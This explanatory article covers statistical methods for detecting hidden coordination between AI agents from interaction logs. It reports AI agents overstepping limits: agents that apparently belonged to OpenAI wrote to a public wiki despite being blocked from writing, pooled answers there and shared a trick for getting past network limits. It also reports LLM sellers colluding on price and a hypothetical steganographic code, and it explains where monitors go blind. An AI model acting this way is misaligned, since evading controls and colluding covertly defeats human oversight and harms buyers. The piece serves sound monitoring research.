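# Detecting hidden influence and coordination between AI agents from their interaction logs

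## What a log records and what there is to detect

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model (LLM), that pursues a goal by sending messages, calling software tools and taking actions. Companies increasingly run several agents together, or send them into markets where they meet agents belonging to someone else. These systems produce an interaction log, a time-ordered record of what each agent sent, received and did. Engineers use logs to find faults, while auditors and safety researchers use them to look for coordination that nobody authorised. Each message may look harmless even when the pattern across agents and rounds does not, so statistical tests are a natural approach. Most of these tests come from econometrics, neuroscience and information theory. How well they can work depends on what the log contains and exactly what the monitor is trying to find.

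### A market with two sellers

In a simple example, two agents, Seller A and Seller B, sell similar products for different owners. In each round, each seller may post a short public message. Both then set their prices simultaneously, and each learns the other's price and its own sales. Economists use similar games. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two LLM sellers compete repeatedly on price, and Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran a similar game for 300 rounds. In both studies, the sellers interacted only through their prices. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a market in which each seller also posts an announcement before every round.

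Lee and Park's numbers give the example a scale. Each unit costs the seller 1. If both sellers choose the best price they can, given what the other charges, they settle near 1.47, the competitive price (economists call it the Nash equilibrium price). A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. Profits can then serve as a score:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{joint-maximum profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

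A score of 0 means ordinary competition and a score of 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would.

After 300 rounds the log holds 600 prices and up to 600 messages. What else it holds depends on who kept it.

| Field | In the two-seller market | What a monitor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The price each seller set | Any view of whether words led to deeds |
| Messages | Public posts, and private ones if any exist | Open agreements |
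| Tool calls | Web look-ups, database queries | Side channels through outside services |
| Timing | When each post and price arrived | The order of events within a round |
| Prompts | The owner's instructions and the text the agent saw before acting | Inputs that both sellers had in common |
| Private information | Costs, stored memory, written reasoning | Innocent reasons for a price change |

The market's operator would normally have the prices and the public posts. The two owners hold the prompts and the private information in separate logs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on LLM trading agents and finds that studies most often record the agents' reasoning and their time-stamped inputs. Only a handful keep records from outside the agent's control, or rerun a decision on identical inputs, and none keeps everything a reviewer would need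 to reconstruct one decision. The records are even less adequate for detecting collusion, because no single firm's records can show it and none of the surveyed studies captures coordination across firms in a live market.

An agent might write in its reasoning text that it is matching its rival, which could make coordination easier to detect. Lee and Park tested whether such text is accurate by comparing what nine LLMs wrote about their pricing with the patterns in their actual prices. In games with three sellers, GPT-5's written account matched its behaviour better than any other model's. Even so, the model charged more than the competitive price.

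### Three routes to coordination

Sellers A and B could keep prices high by agreeing openly in words, by using a private code, or by responding to shared incentives without exchanging any message.

Open agreement is the simplest form of coordination. For example, Seller A posts that both should hold their price at 1.90, and Seller B replies that it will. Such messages seem to matter. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could message one another.

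It has also happened outside the laboratory. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity was on a dormant German wiki. The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually for five questions in a row, with a generous allowance for the first and sometimes about a minute for each of the others. Their developers let them read the internet and blocked them from writing to it, but the agents found wiki software that accepted edits through ordinary read requests.

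The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that many agents were working through the same list at different speeds, so one that was ahead could help one that was behind. One agent posted a figure for Nevada, and another agent that received the Nevada question twenty minutes later answered it instantly. On 20 June an agent posted a trick for getting past the network limits, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked.

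The posts were in plain text, so no statistics were needed to detect them. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and began cleaning up. The four researchers were not involved in that effort. According to Reuters, they came across the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent behaviour. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes their method, which was to ask another LLM what kinds of software might accept writes through read requests. Its list included early wikis. OpenAI later confirmed the incident and, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), classed it as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions. The case is strong evidence that agents will coordinate in the open when a task rewards it, but much weaker evidence about anything subtler. The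 researchers had only the wiki text, not the agents' reasoning, and a search that relies on reading plain text would probably have missed a code.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), the paper that began this line of research, is about codes. It defines collusion as agents coordinating "in ways that deviate from the system designer's intended rules". Collusion is *secret* when the agents also hide their communication in channels that look innocent, using steganography, the practice of concealing a message in harmless-looking content. For example, Seller A might end its post with a full stop whenever it intends to raise its price and leave the full stop out otherwise. Someone reading the log would see two sellers chatting about the weather. The paper appeared in early 2024 and then at that year's NeurIPS conference, where Motwani and colleagues presented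 it as establishing a subfield.

They argue that an agent's objective could itself favour such behaviour. Suppose the objective combines a main goal, such as profit, with a penalty for breaking conditions attached to that goal. If collusion raises profit and the penalty falls only on agents that get caught, undetected collusion scores higher than honest conduct, and honest conduct can score higher than open collusion. The agents need not intend to deceive, because optimising a badly specified objective could be enough. The argument holds only if the agents can communicate in a secret code, and Motwani and colleagues found that this skill was limited in the models of the time but rose with general capability.

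In the remaining route, agents coordinate without an agreement or a code. Fish and colleagues told each seller in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. They did not hint that it should cooperate, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices. Prices still rose quickly above the competitive level. Adding a remark that lower prices can bring more sales weakened the effect but did not remove it, and the main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same sensitivity to wording with DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices stayed further from the monopoly level. As in human markets, sellers probably avoid cutting prices because they expect rivals to respond with cuts of their own. One seller in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reasoned that undercutting "could lead to a price war".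 High prices became harder to sustain in those experiments as the number of sellers grew.

Economists call this tacit collusion. A definition based on the designer's rules may miss it, since a market may have no rule against matching a rival's price. A broader definition that covers it is coordination that serves the agents or their owners against the rules *or the interests* of the wider system, which here includes the buyers.

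Prices can also move together without coordination. Suppose both owners built their seller on the same LLM. When a supplier announces a cost increase, both agents read the announcement and add ten cents in the same round, because two copies of one model tend to react alike. Ren and colleagues cite a simulated market in which similar prompts were enough to produce correlated behaviour. Hidden dependence is a statistical link between agents that no logged and permitted channel accounts for. The monitor would find it here if the log omitted the supplier's announcement, and would also find it if the agents used the full-stop code.

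### Measuring dependence in bits

Information theory supplies a unit for such links. The starting point is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is usually easy to guess. A coin with two heads has 0 bits.

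Now let one coin stand for Seller A and another for Seller B, with heads meaning that the seller raises its price this round. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one coin tells you about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair taken together. Two separate fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their mutual information is zero. If the coins always land the same way, the pair has only 1 bit of entropy and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they always land opposite ways, which an ordinary count of matches would treat very differently. Coins that agree nine times in ten share about 0.53 bits. Motwani and colleagues use the same quantity in their account of steganography: a hidden channel carries something only if the mutual information between the secret message and the receiver's decoding of it is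 above zero.

The supplier's announcement calls for one more step. *Conditional mutual information*, written $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is the number of bits that $X$ and $Y$ still share once $Z$ is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) + H(Y \mid Z) - H(X,Y \mid Z)$$

Each term on the right is the average entropy that remains once $Z$ is known. Let $Z$ be a third fair coin that shows whether the supplier raised its price, and let both sellers copy it. Their moves share 1 bit of information, all of it due to the supplier. Given $Z$, both moves are certain, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

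Conditioning can also mislead. Two independent tosses of a fair coin have zero mutual information. But if $Z$ records whether the tosses match, anyone who knows $Z$ can work out one toss from the other, so their mutual information conditional on $Z$ is 1 bit. Similarly, a monitor that conditions on something both sellers affect, such as total sales in the market, can make independent sellers appear linked.

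Neither measure has a direction, since $I(X;Y)$ equals $I(Y;X)$. Measures that do have one, such as transfer entropy, bring in the order of events.

### False alarms and missed cases

These quantities describe the process that produces the log, but a monitor has only a finite sample from that process. Two unrelated coins, each tossed twenty times, will almost never give an estimated mutual information of exactly zero. The monitor therefore has to decide how large an estimate is too large to attribute to chance.

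Statisticians begin from a *null hypothesis*, the default explanation, which they reject only if the evidence against it is strong. Here it might be that Sellers A and B each raise their price in half of all rounds, independently of one another. Over twenty rounds, they would then make the same move about ten times. A monitor might raise an alarm at fifteen or more matches. Independent sellers would match that often about 2 percent of the time, which is the test's *false-positive rate*. Its *power* is the chance of an alarm when there is something to detect. If the sellers match in 90 percent of rounds, the power is about 99 percent. If they match in 75 percent of rounds, it falls to 62 percent, and at 60 percent of rounds it falls to 13 percent. In a short log, the absence of an alarm is therefore little evidence against weak coordination.

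The same arithmetic applies to published results. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents in a cooperative task a secret channel, without telling them to misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to the other agents than in runs without the channel. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to gain or lose, 11 or more would gain about one time in three, so the count alone is not much evidence. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of 19 gained, and 15 or more would do so by chance about one time in a hundred. Messages and actions also gave different results. In the uninstructed runs, an LLM judge that read the conversations gave clearly higher collusion scores for only 2 of the 19 models. Elsewhere, agents planned in text to collude but then often chose innocent actions.

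Everything so far took independence as the null hypothesis. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) uses a more demanding one, that nobody colludes. This includes honest groups that look suspicious: agents who coordinate in private for a good reason, agents who openly lean towards the same choice because of cost, and agents who are told to collude and refuse. Their agents discuss a case in committee and then vote. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt one published type of detector, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. It flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers, though it would have seemed excellent if tested only against ordinary honest agents.

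Reading the public discussion had the opposite weakness, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the favoured option before the vote. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hundred honest episodes, the best detector they could build from public positions caught only 5 percent of attempts.

### Dependence, influence and collusion

Dependence means that knowing what Seller A did helps one guess what Seller B did. The supplier's announcement is enough to produce it. Influence is causal, meaning that Seller B would have acted differently if Seller A had. The index of collusion in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* shows how easily the two are confused. It takes the rate at which both sellers deceive buyers when both have announced that they will, and subtracts the rate at which both deceive buyers overall. A positive score means that joint deception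 is more common when both sellers have announced it. But each seller may have announced what it was going to do anyway, and neither may have paid attention to the other.

Influence does not establish collusion either. If Seller B cuts its price because Seller A cut first, A has influenced B, and the buyers are better off. Calling conduct collusion also requires a standard that it violates, and a log of prices and timestamps does not contain one. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem. The line between harmful collusion and useful cooperation depends on context, and they doubt that current detection algorithms can distinguish the two.

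Sellers can also coordinate without any statistical dependence between their prices. Suppose the two sellers settled on 1.92 before the first round and never changed it. Their profit score would be 1, but a test for dependence between the prices would detect none, because a constant price series has zero entropy and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

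## Granger tests: predicting one agent from another's past

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a market in which Seller B follows Seller A from one in which A follows B. The order of events in the log can help separate the two cases, and the Granger test is the best-known test that uses it. The test compares two forecasts of B's next price, one from B's past prices alone and one that also uses A's. If A's past prices improve the forecast by more than chance would explain, the analyst draws an arrow from A to B.

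### Granger's definition

The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one series has a causal influence on another if knowledge of it improves predictions of the other. Wiener offered no practical way to apply the idea. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, supplied one. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and let $\sigma^2(X \mid U)$ be the variance of the error that remains when someone predicts $X$ from $U$ as well as possible. Then $Y$ causes $X$ if

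$$\sigma^2(X \mid U) < \sigma^2(X \mid U - Y)$$

where $U - Y$ is the same information without the history of $Y$. If $X$ also causes $Y$, Granger calls the relationship feedback.

Nobody has all the information in the universe, so Granger replaced $U$ with a set of series that the analyst chooses, and added conditions that make the definition testable. The forecasts are linear, which means they are weighted sums of past values. The series are stationary, meaning their average, spread and other statistical properties stay the same over time. They also contain some randomness, and causes come before effects. Granger called the resulting concept "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D", where D is the chosen set of series.

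Granger warned that the test may find spurious causality between the two sellers if a third series drives both and D omits it. A one-way influence can also look instantaneous, or seem to run both ways, when agents react within seconds but the log holds only one price per hour.

### The test, step by step

Write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the prices that Sellers A and B set in round $t$. To test for an arrow from A to B, the monitor fits two regressions, choosing the weights in each that make the squared forecast errors as small as possible. The restricted regression uses B's own last two prices:

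$$b_t = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 b_{t-1} + \alpha_2 b_{t-2} + e_t$$

The full regression adds A's last two prices:

$$b_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{t-1} + \beta_2 b_{t-2} + \gamma_1 a_{t-1} + \gamma_2 a_{t-2} + u_t$$

Here $e_t$ and $u_t$ are the forecast errors. The null hypothesis is that $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both zero, which means A's past does not improve the forecast.

Both regressions look back two rounds, or two *lags*. A poor choice of this number can create false arrows. Analysts usually choose the number with the lowest score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both scores fall as the fit improves and rise with every extra coefficient. BIC has the heavier penalty in all but very short logs, so it tends to give fewer lags. Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, an introduction to the method for neuroscientists, report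 that with very long recordings AIC often keeps falling as lags are added, in which case BIC may work better. They also advise checking that the remaining errors look like pure noise, because any pattern in them means that the regression leaves something out.

The full regression always fits the log at least as well as the restricted one, since it has more coefficients to adjust. The monitor therefore needs to know whether the improvement is larger than two useless coefficients would produce. The F statistic divides the improvement per added coefficient by the error that remains:

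$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{restricted}} - \text{RSS}_{\text{full}})/q}{\text{RSS}_{\text{full}}/(n-k)}$$

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total of the squared forecast errors. $q$ is the number of added coefficients, $n$ is the number of usable rounds, and $k$ is the number of coefficients in the full regression.

Consider a log of 300 rounds. The first two rounds lack a two-round history, which leaves 298. The full regression has five coefficients, two of them new. Suppose that the residual sum of squares is 120 without A's past and 112 with it. Then

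$$F = \frac{(120-112)/2}{112/(298-5)} \approx 10.5$$

If A's past were irrelevant, and the errors were independent and roughly normal, F would exceed about 3.0 in 5 percent of such logs and reach 10.5 in about four out of 100,000. The monitor therefore rejects the null hypothesis and draws an arrow from A to B. It then swaps the sellers' roles to test for an arrow from B to A.

But the improvement is small. If the prices are in cents, the typical forecast error falls from about 0.64 cents to 0.62. With 298 usable rounds, a 2 percent reduction in the residual sum of squares is enough for significance, and with ten times as many rounds, 0.2 percent would be enough. An arrow inferred from a long log may therefore represent an influence too weak to matter to any buyer. Ding and colleagues measure strength separately, as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances. It is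 about 0.07 in this example and would be zero if A's past did not improve the forecast.

### What a significant result supports

The result supports only the claim that, in this log, A's last two prices helped to predict B's price in a linear model that already contained B's last two prices. Hendry (2017), in a paper also titled *Granger Causality*, objects to the common habit of inferring more from such results. The test measures relevance among the variables the analyst included. According to Hendry, it could reveal causality only if those variables provably included everything there is to know.

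A's past prices can improve the forecast of B's price even if A doesn't influence B. For example, B might respond only to a supplier's costs, which A's price tracks closely. Omitting a variable such as these costs can also hide a real link. A link may also hold for only part of the log. If B followed A for fifty rounds and then ignored it, a single regression over all 300 rounds would mix the two periods.

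A missing arrow is also weak evidence that there is no influence. Suppose B ignores A's price unless A undercuts B by more than ten cents. If A rarely does so, a linear regression may barely detect this influence. The arrows also don't cover what happens within a round. Ding and colleagues split the total linear dependence between two series into an influence in each direction and an instantaneous part, which may come from something outside both series. If both sellers raise their prices in the same round after reading the same announcement, the link belongs mainly to the instantaneous part.

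According to Hendry and Teräsvirta's memoir *Clive Granger* (2013), Granger meant his test as a forecasting exercise and was disappointed that researchers mostly ran it on the same data they had used to fit the regressions. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) used forecasts to test whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, arguing that forecasts of data not used in the fitting give the best information. In the two-seller market, the monitor could fit both regressions to the first 200 rounds, forecast the last 100, and compare the errors. Coefficients that only fit noise would tend to make those forecasts worse. This guards against overfitting but not against omitted variables, and Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that adding variables can reverse a finding.

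Even if seller A's past prices predict seller B's prices very well, this doesn't prove that A influences B or that the two collude. The meaning of the result depends largely on what information the market lets the agents see. If A's prices are public, the result is unremarkable, because any competent seller watches its rivals. But if the operator had prevented B from seeing A's prices, the same result would be a sign of hidden dependence and worth investigating.

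### More than two agents

Three sellers form six ordered pairs, so the monitor can run six tests and draw the significant results as a network of arrows. Ten sellers form 90. The simplest approach is pairwise, where each test uses data from only the two sellers in the pair. This can produce arrows between sellers that have no direct influence on each other.

If Seller B copies Seller A's price after one round and Seller C copies it after two, B's past prices will help predict C's price even if C never looks at B. In a chain where A influences B and B influences C, a pairwise test may also find a link from A to C that exists only because of B.

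The conditional Granger test deals with both cases by adding the third seller's past to both regressions. To test for an arrow from A to C, the restricted regression contains the past prices of B and C, and the full regression contains those of all three sellers. Ding and colleagues define the strength of the conditional influence as

$$F_{A \to C \mid B} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance without A's past}}{\text{error variance with A's past}}$$

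where both variances come from regressions that include B's past. (Despite the letter, this quantity is not the F statistic.) If A affects C only through B, it is zero.

One study compared pairwise and conditional Granger tests on simulated data with known links. In one simulation, influence ran along a chain of three series. Another added a direct link from the start of the chain to its end. Each had 500 runs of 100 time points. Pairwise tests gave very similar results for the two designs, while the conditional test gave almost zero direct influence from start to end for the chain and a clear influence where the direct link existed. In a larger network, one series drove two others with delays of two and three steps. A pairwise test showed a false link between the two driven series, which conditioning removed.

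These conditions were favourable because the links were linear and the data included every relevant series. A monitor cannot condition on a supplier's announcement or a private message that is missing from the log. The regressions also grow quickly with the number of sellers and lags. With ten sellers and five lags, each full regression has 51 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 300 rounds.

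### Arrows among three LLM sellers

Lee and Park applied Granger tests to LLM sellers in September 2026. They ran a three-seller game as well as the two-seller one, again for 300 rounds. With three sellers, the competitive price is about 1.37 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 2.00. Before each round, every seller saw its own previous price, both rivals' previous prices and its own cumulative profit. As in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the prompt asked for long-run profit, and half the runs added the remark about lower prices. All the sellers in a run used the same model, and each of the eight models played six runs, for a total of 48.

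For each run, Lee and Park tested all six ordered pairs at the 5 percent level, using AIC to choose the number of lags, up to five. They then sorted the networks by shape. In 26 runs, the network was what they call a star, in which one seller's past prices predict those of both rivals. Five runs had all six arrows, three had none, and the other 14 had a mixture. The table shows these patterns beside each model's average profit score, which is negative when sellers earn less than they would under ordinary competition.

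| Model | Score, two sellers | Score, three sellers | Most common network with three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | Star, 4 of 6 runs |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | All six arrows, 5 of 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | Star, 3 of 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | Star, 5 of 6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | Mixed, 3 of 6 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | Star, 3 of 6 |
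| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | Star, 3 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | Star, 5 of 6 |

The arrows do not correspond to collusion. Only GPT-5's sellers ever produced all six arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5, but the run Lee and Park present as representative of it has only one arrow. Llama-3.1 8B scored lowest and charged less than its own costs, the opposite of cartel pricing, yet its runs still contained arrows. The star was the most common network for six of the eight models, including the highest and lowest scorers.

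Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. With three sellers, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is only 0.09, and the standard deviation across Sonnet's three runs under the plain profit instruction was 0.69, so the data are not enough to establish that Sonnet colluded more. The gap was much wider with two sellers, but Lee and Park did not build this kind of network for those games. The published counts also conflict. Llama is reported to have stars in five of its six runs, but Lee and Park's appendix also attributes all three empty networks to Llama. Sonnet's single-arrow run is labeled a "star", although a star needs at least two arrows. The broader mismatch remains despite these problems, because Mistral 7B priced close to the competitive level and had stars in five of six runs.

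The tests were also pairwise, so an arrow may reflect an indirect influence. In principle, a ring in which A influences B, B influences C and C influences A could produce all six arrows from three direct links. Lee and Park used a second method, PCMCI+, which tries to remove indirect paths, but only in the two-seller games. Their simulation does avoid some of the usual problems with omitted variables, because costs were fixed, demand had no random shocks, and the researchers logged everything in each seller's prompt.

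Lee and Park used the arrows as evidence of what sellers did, which they compared with what sellers wrote. They did not design the study to test whether arrows can detect collusion, and they reported no detection rate or false-positive rate for them. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may price differently. For oversight, Lee and Park recommend examining the prices themselves, for example by checking whether they stay above the competitive benchmark.

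### Why arrows and collusion come apart

This is partly because competitors react to one another too. Competition economists use Granger tests to decide which products compete. *HMG Review Project* (Nieberding, 2009), a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, lists them among the price tests routinely used to define a market. The premise is that products in the same market should have systematically related prices. On that reading, an arrow between two sellers is evidence that they are rivals.

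The regression weights don't show whether prices are competitive either. If Seller B always charges one cent less than A's last price, the regression gives that price a weight of 1. It gives the same weight if B always matches A's last price exactly, and only the constant term differs. Yet persistent undercutting pushes prices down towards cost, while matching can keep them high, because A gains little from a cut that B will copy in the next round. To tell a high price from a competitive one, the monitor needs a benchmark. Lee and Park could calculate theirs because they wrote the demand function, but the operator of a real market would have to estimate it.

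Some reactions help sustain collusion. Fish and colleagues ran a regression on their sellers' prices and found a pattern consistent with reward and punishment. A seller answered a rival's low price with low prices of its own for several rounds, and this response faded over time. The response was steeper under the instructions that also led to higher prices. This is probably the best evidence that dependence on a rival's past can carry information about collusion. But one would also expect a fading response to a price cut from a competitor adjusting to a rival, so the pattern is hard to interpret without the price level.

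A breakdown of coordination can also add arrows. In the three-seller run that Lee and Park plot for GPT-5, a price war broke out partway through and prices later recovered. Such a run violates Granger's condition that the series be stationary. Hendry explains that when an analyst ignores such a shift, another variable's past can act as a proxy for it, and the test will probably find a link. GPT-5's arrows may therefore be partly due to the price war, when coordination was failing. Llama's steadily falling prices violate the same condition.

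The other part of the explanation is that a constant collusive price leaves a Granger test nothing to predict, just as it leaves mutual information at zero. Granger noted that if a series' own past predicts it perfectly, nothing else can be a cause of it under his definition. If Seller B's price never moves, the restricted regression has a residual sum of squares of zero. A's past cannot improve on that, and the F statistic becomes zero divided by zero. If instead A's price is constant while B's varies, A's past is a repeated number, which the regression cannot separate from its constant term.

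Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this in the three-seller run that Lee and Park plot. Its sellers reached a stable price near the joint maximum within 20 rounds and stayed there, so almost all of the adjustment happened in those rounds. A monitor could test that period alone, but with two lags and two sellers it would have only 18 usable rounds. A's past would then have to reduce the residual sum of squares by about 37 percent to reach significance, compared with 2 percent in the full log. The reason prices stay high may not appear in the log. If each seller holds its price because it expects retaliation for a cut, and nobody ever cuts, the retaliation never happens and no regression can detect it.

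Human cartels can also keep prices stable. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation more than tripled. The consultancy Oxera (2018) explains that cartels have reason to avoid price changes because each one requires members to communicate, which is costly, and a visible change may attract the authorities. LLM sellers that coordinate only through their prices don't need to arrange meetings, but changing a price is still risky if a rival might mistake it for the start of a price war.

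However, steady prices don't prove there is a cartel. Costs and demand never change in Lee and Park's market, so a Granger test would have as little price variation to analyze if three sellers had settled on the competitive price of 1.37 as if they had held their prices at 2.00.

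## Transfer entropy and directed information

Transfer entropy measures, in bits, how much A's past helps predict B's next step beyond what can be predicted from B's own past. A linear Granger test measures the same kind of predictive gain, but it can barely detect a rival's influence on a seller that reacts only when undercut by at least ten cents. It also can't be applied directly to messages, because they aren't numbers. Transfer entropy assumes nothing about the shape of the link and works with any source of probabilities, including a language model that predicts text, but it usually needs more data.

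### Giving mutual information a direction

A simple way to give mutual information a direction is to shift one series in time and compute the bits that A's last price shares with B's next one. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that a time shift does not separate information that passed from A to B from information that both already had through a shared history or a common input. Suppose both sellers alternate in step between a high and a low price, out of a habit that predates the log. A's last price predicts B's next price perfectly, so the shifted mutual information is 1 bit, even though B's own last price predicts it just as well.

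Schreiber's solution starts from what would be true if A had no influence on B. Write $b_t$ for B's move in round $t$, and $b^-$ and $a^-$ for the two sellers' past moves. Without influence, learning A's past would leave the probabilities of B's next move unchanged:

$$p(b_t \mid b^-) = p(b_t \mid b^-, a^-)$$

Transfer entropy measures how far the process departs from this equation. For each round, take the probability of B's actual move given both pasts, divide it by the probability given B's past alone, and take the base-2 logarithm. The average is the transfer entropy:

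$$T_{A \to B} = \sum p(b_t, b^-, a^-)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b_t \mid b^-, a^-)}{p(b_t \mid b^-)}$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the same quantity is a difference between two entropies:

$$T_{A \to B} = H(b_t \mid b^-) - H(b_t \mid b^-, a^-) = I(b_t; a^- \mid b^-)$$

Here $H(b_t \mid b^-)$ is the uncertainty about B's next move given B's past, and $H(b_t \mid b^-, a^-)$ is the uncertainty that remains given A's past as well. Transfer entropy is therefore the mutual information between A's past and B's next move, conditional on B's past. For the two sellers that alternate out of habit, both entropies are zero, so the transfer entropy is also zero.

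Now let Seller A flip a fair coin each round and raise its price on heads. Seller B copies A's previous move, except in a random 10 percent of rounds, when it does the opposite. A's flips are independent, so B's past does not help predict its next move, and $H(b_t \mid b^-)$ is 1 bit. Someone who also knows A's last flip will guess B's move correctly nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per round. In the other direction, A's next flip is a fair coin whatever either seller did before, so both entropies are 1 bit and the transfer entropy from B to A is zero.

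*Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) uses the individual terms of the transfer entropy average to define a local transfer entropy for each moment. In the copying example, a round in which B copies A scores 0.85 bits, and a round in which B does the opposite scores −2.32 bits because A's past predicted B's action wrongly. The average over all rounds is still 0.53 bits. A monitor can use the local scores to find the rounds that account for a high average and read the messages around them.

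Transfer entropy can also detect links that a linear regression misses. Suppose B has two price levels and switches from one to the other whenever A's last flip was heads. By itself, A's flip carries no information about whether B's next price will be high or low, so the shifted mutual information is zero and a linear Granger test will find nothing beyond chance. But B's current price and A's flip together determine B's next price, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. This is an example of synergy, information that two sources give only together. Schreiber found the same pattern in a simulated chain of units, each weakly driven by its neighbour. Shifted mutual information was consistent with zero, while transfer entropy was positive in the direction of influence and consistent with zero in the opposite direction.

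### Common drivers and close followers

As in the conditional Granger test, the monitor can add the past $c^-$ of a third series to the condition:

$$T_{A \to B \mid C} = I(b_t; a^- \mid b^-, c^-)$$

Suppose a supplier raises or lowers its price at random, and Seller A copies the change after one round and Seller B after two. The transfer entropy from A to B is then 1 bit, although B never looks at A. Conditioning on the supplier's last two moves reduces it to zero. Conditioning on only the last move would leave it at 1 bit, because B is reacting to the move before that, so the monitor needs enough of the supplier's history as well as the right series.

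Schreiber designed transfer entropy to ignore correlations due to common inputs, but it can exclude a common driver only if that driver is known. In one of Schreiber's examples, recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, more information appeared to flow from heart rate to breathing than the other way. Schreiber added that both could be responding to a common external trigger.

A transfer entropy of zero does not rule out influence either. In another of Schreiber's simulations, each unit again drove the next, but at one coupling strength the units settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The transfer entropy was then zero despite the coupling, while the mutual information was 1 bit. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) states that causal interaction can force two systems into identical synchronisation, which leaves effectively no transfer to measure.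 *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) describes a related effect, in which correlation between two series lowers both measures. This matters for detecting collusion, because the better sellers A and B coordinate, the less A's past may add to what B's own past already predicts about B's behaviour.

### The Gaussian case

Transfer entropy and the Granger measure are the same thing when the data are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the values follows a bell curve. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved this in a few lines. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance $\sigma^2$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ bits. When one such entropy is subtracted from another, the constants cancel:

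$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{restricted}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{full}}}$$

These are the error variances of the two Granger regressions, the first without A's past and the second with it. Granger strength is the natural logarithm of the same ratio, so it is exactly twice the transfer entropy when transfer entropy also uses natural logarithms. The result also holds for the conditional versions. In the earlier regression example, the Granger strength of about 0.07 corresponds to a transfer entropy of about 0.05 bits per round.

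For Gaussian data, transfer entropy therefore has no advantage over the Granger test, and the Granger test is more practical because its statistic has a known large-sample distribution when there is no link. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy and expected significance testing to be hard. With other kinds of data, a nonzero Granger measure still implies nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when the Granger measure is zero, as with the seller that switches price levels. Prices that stay fixed for many rounds and then jump are far from Gaussian, so a monitor of LLM sellers could reasonably run the Granger test first and then use transfer entropy to look for links that the first test missed.

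### Directed information over a whole log

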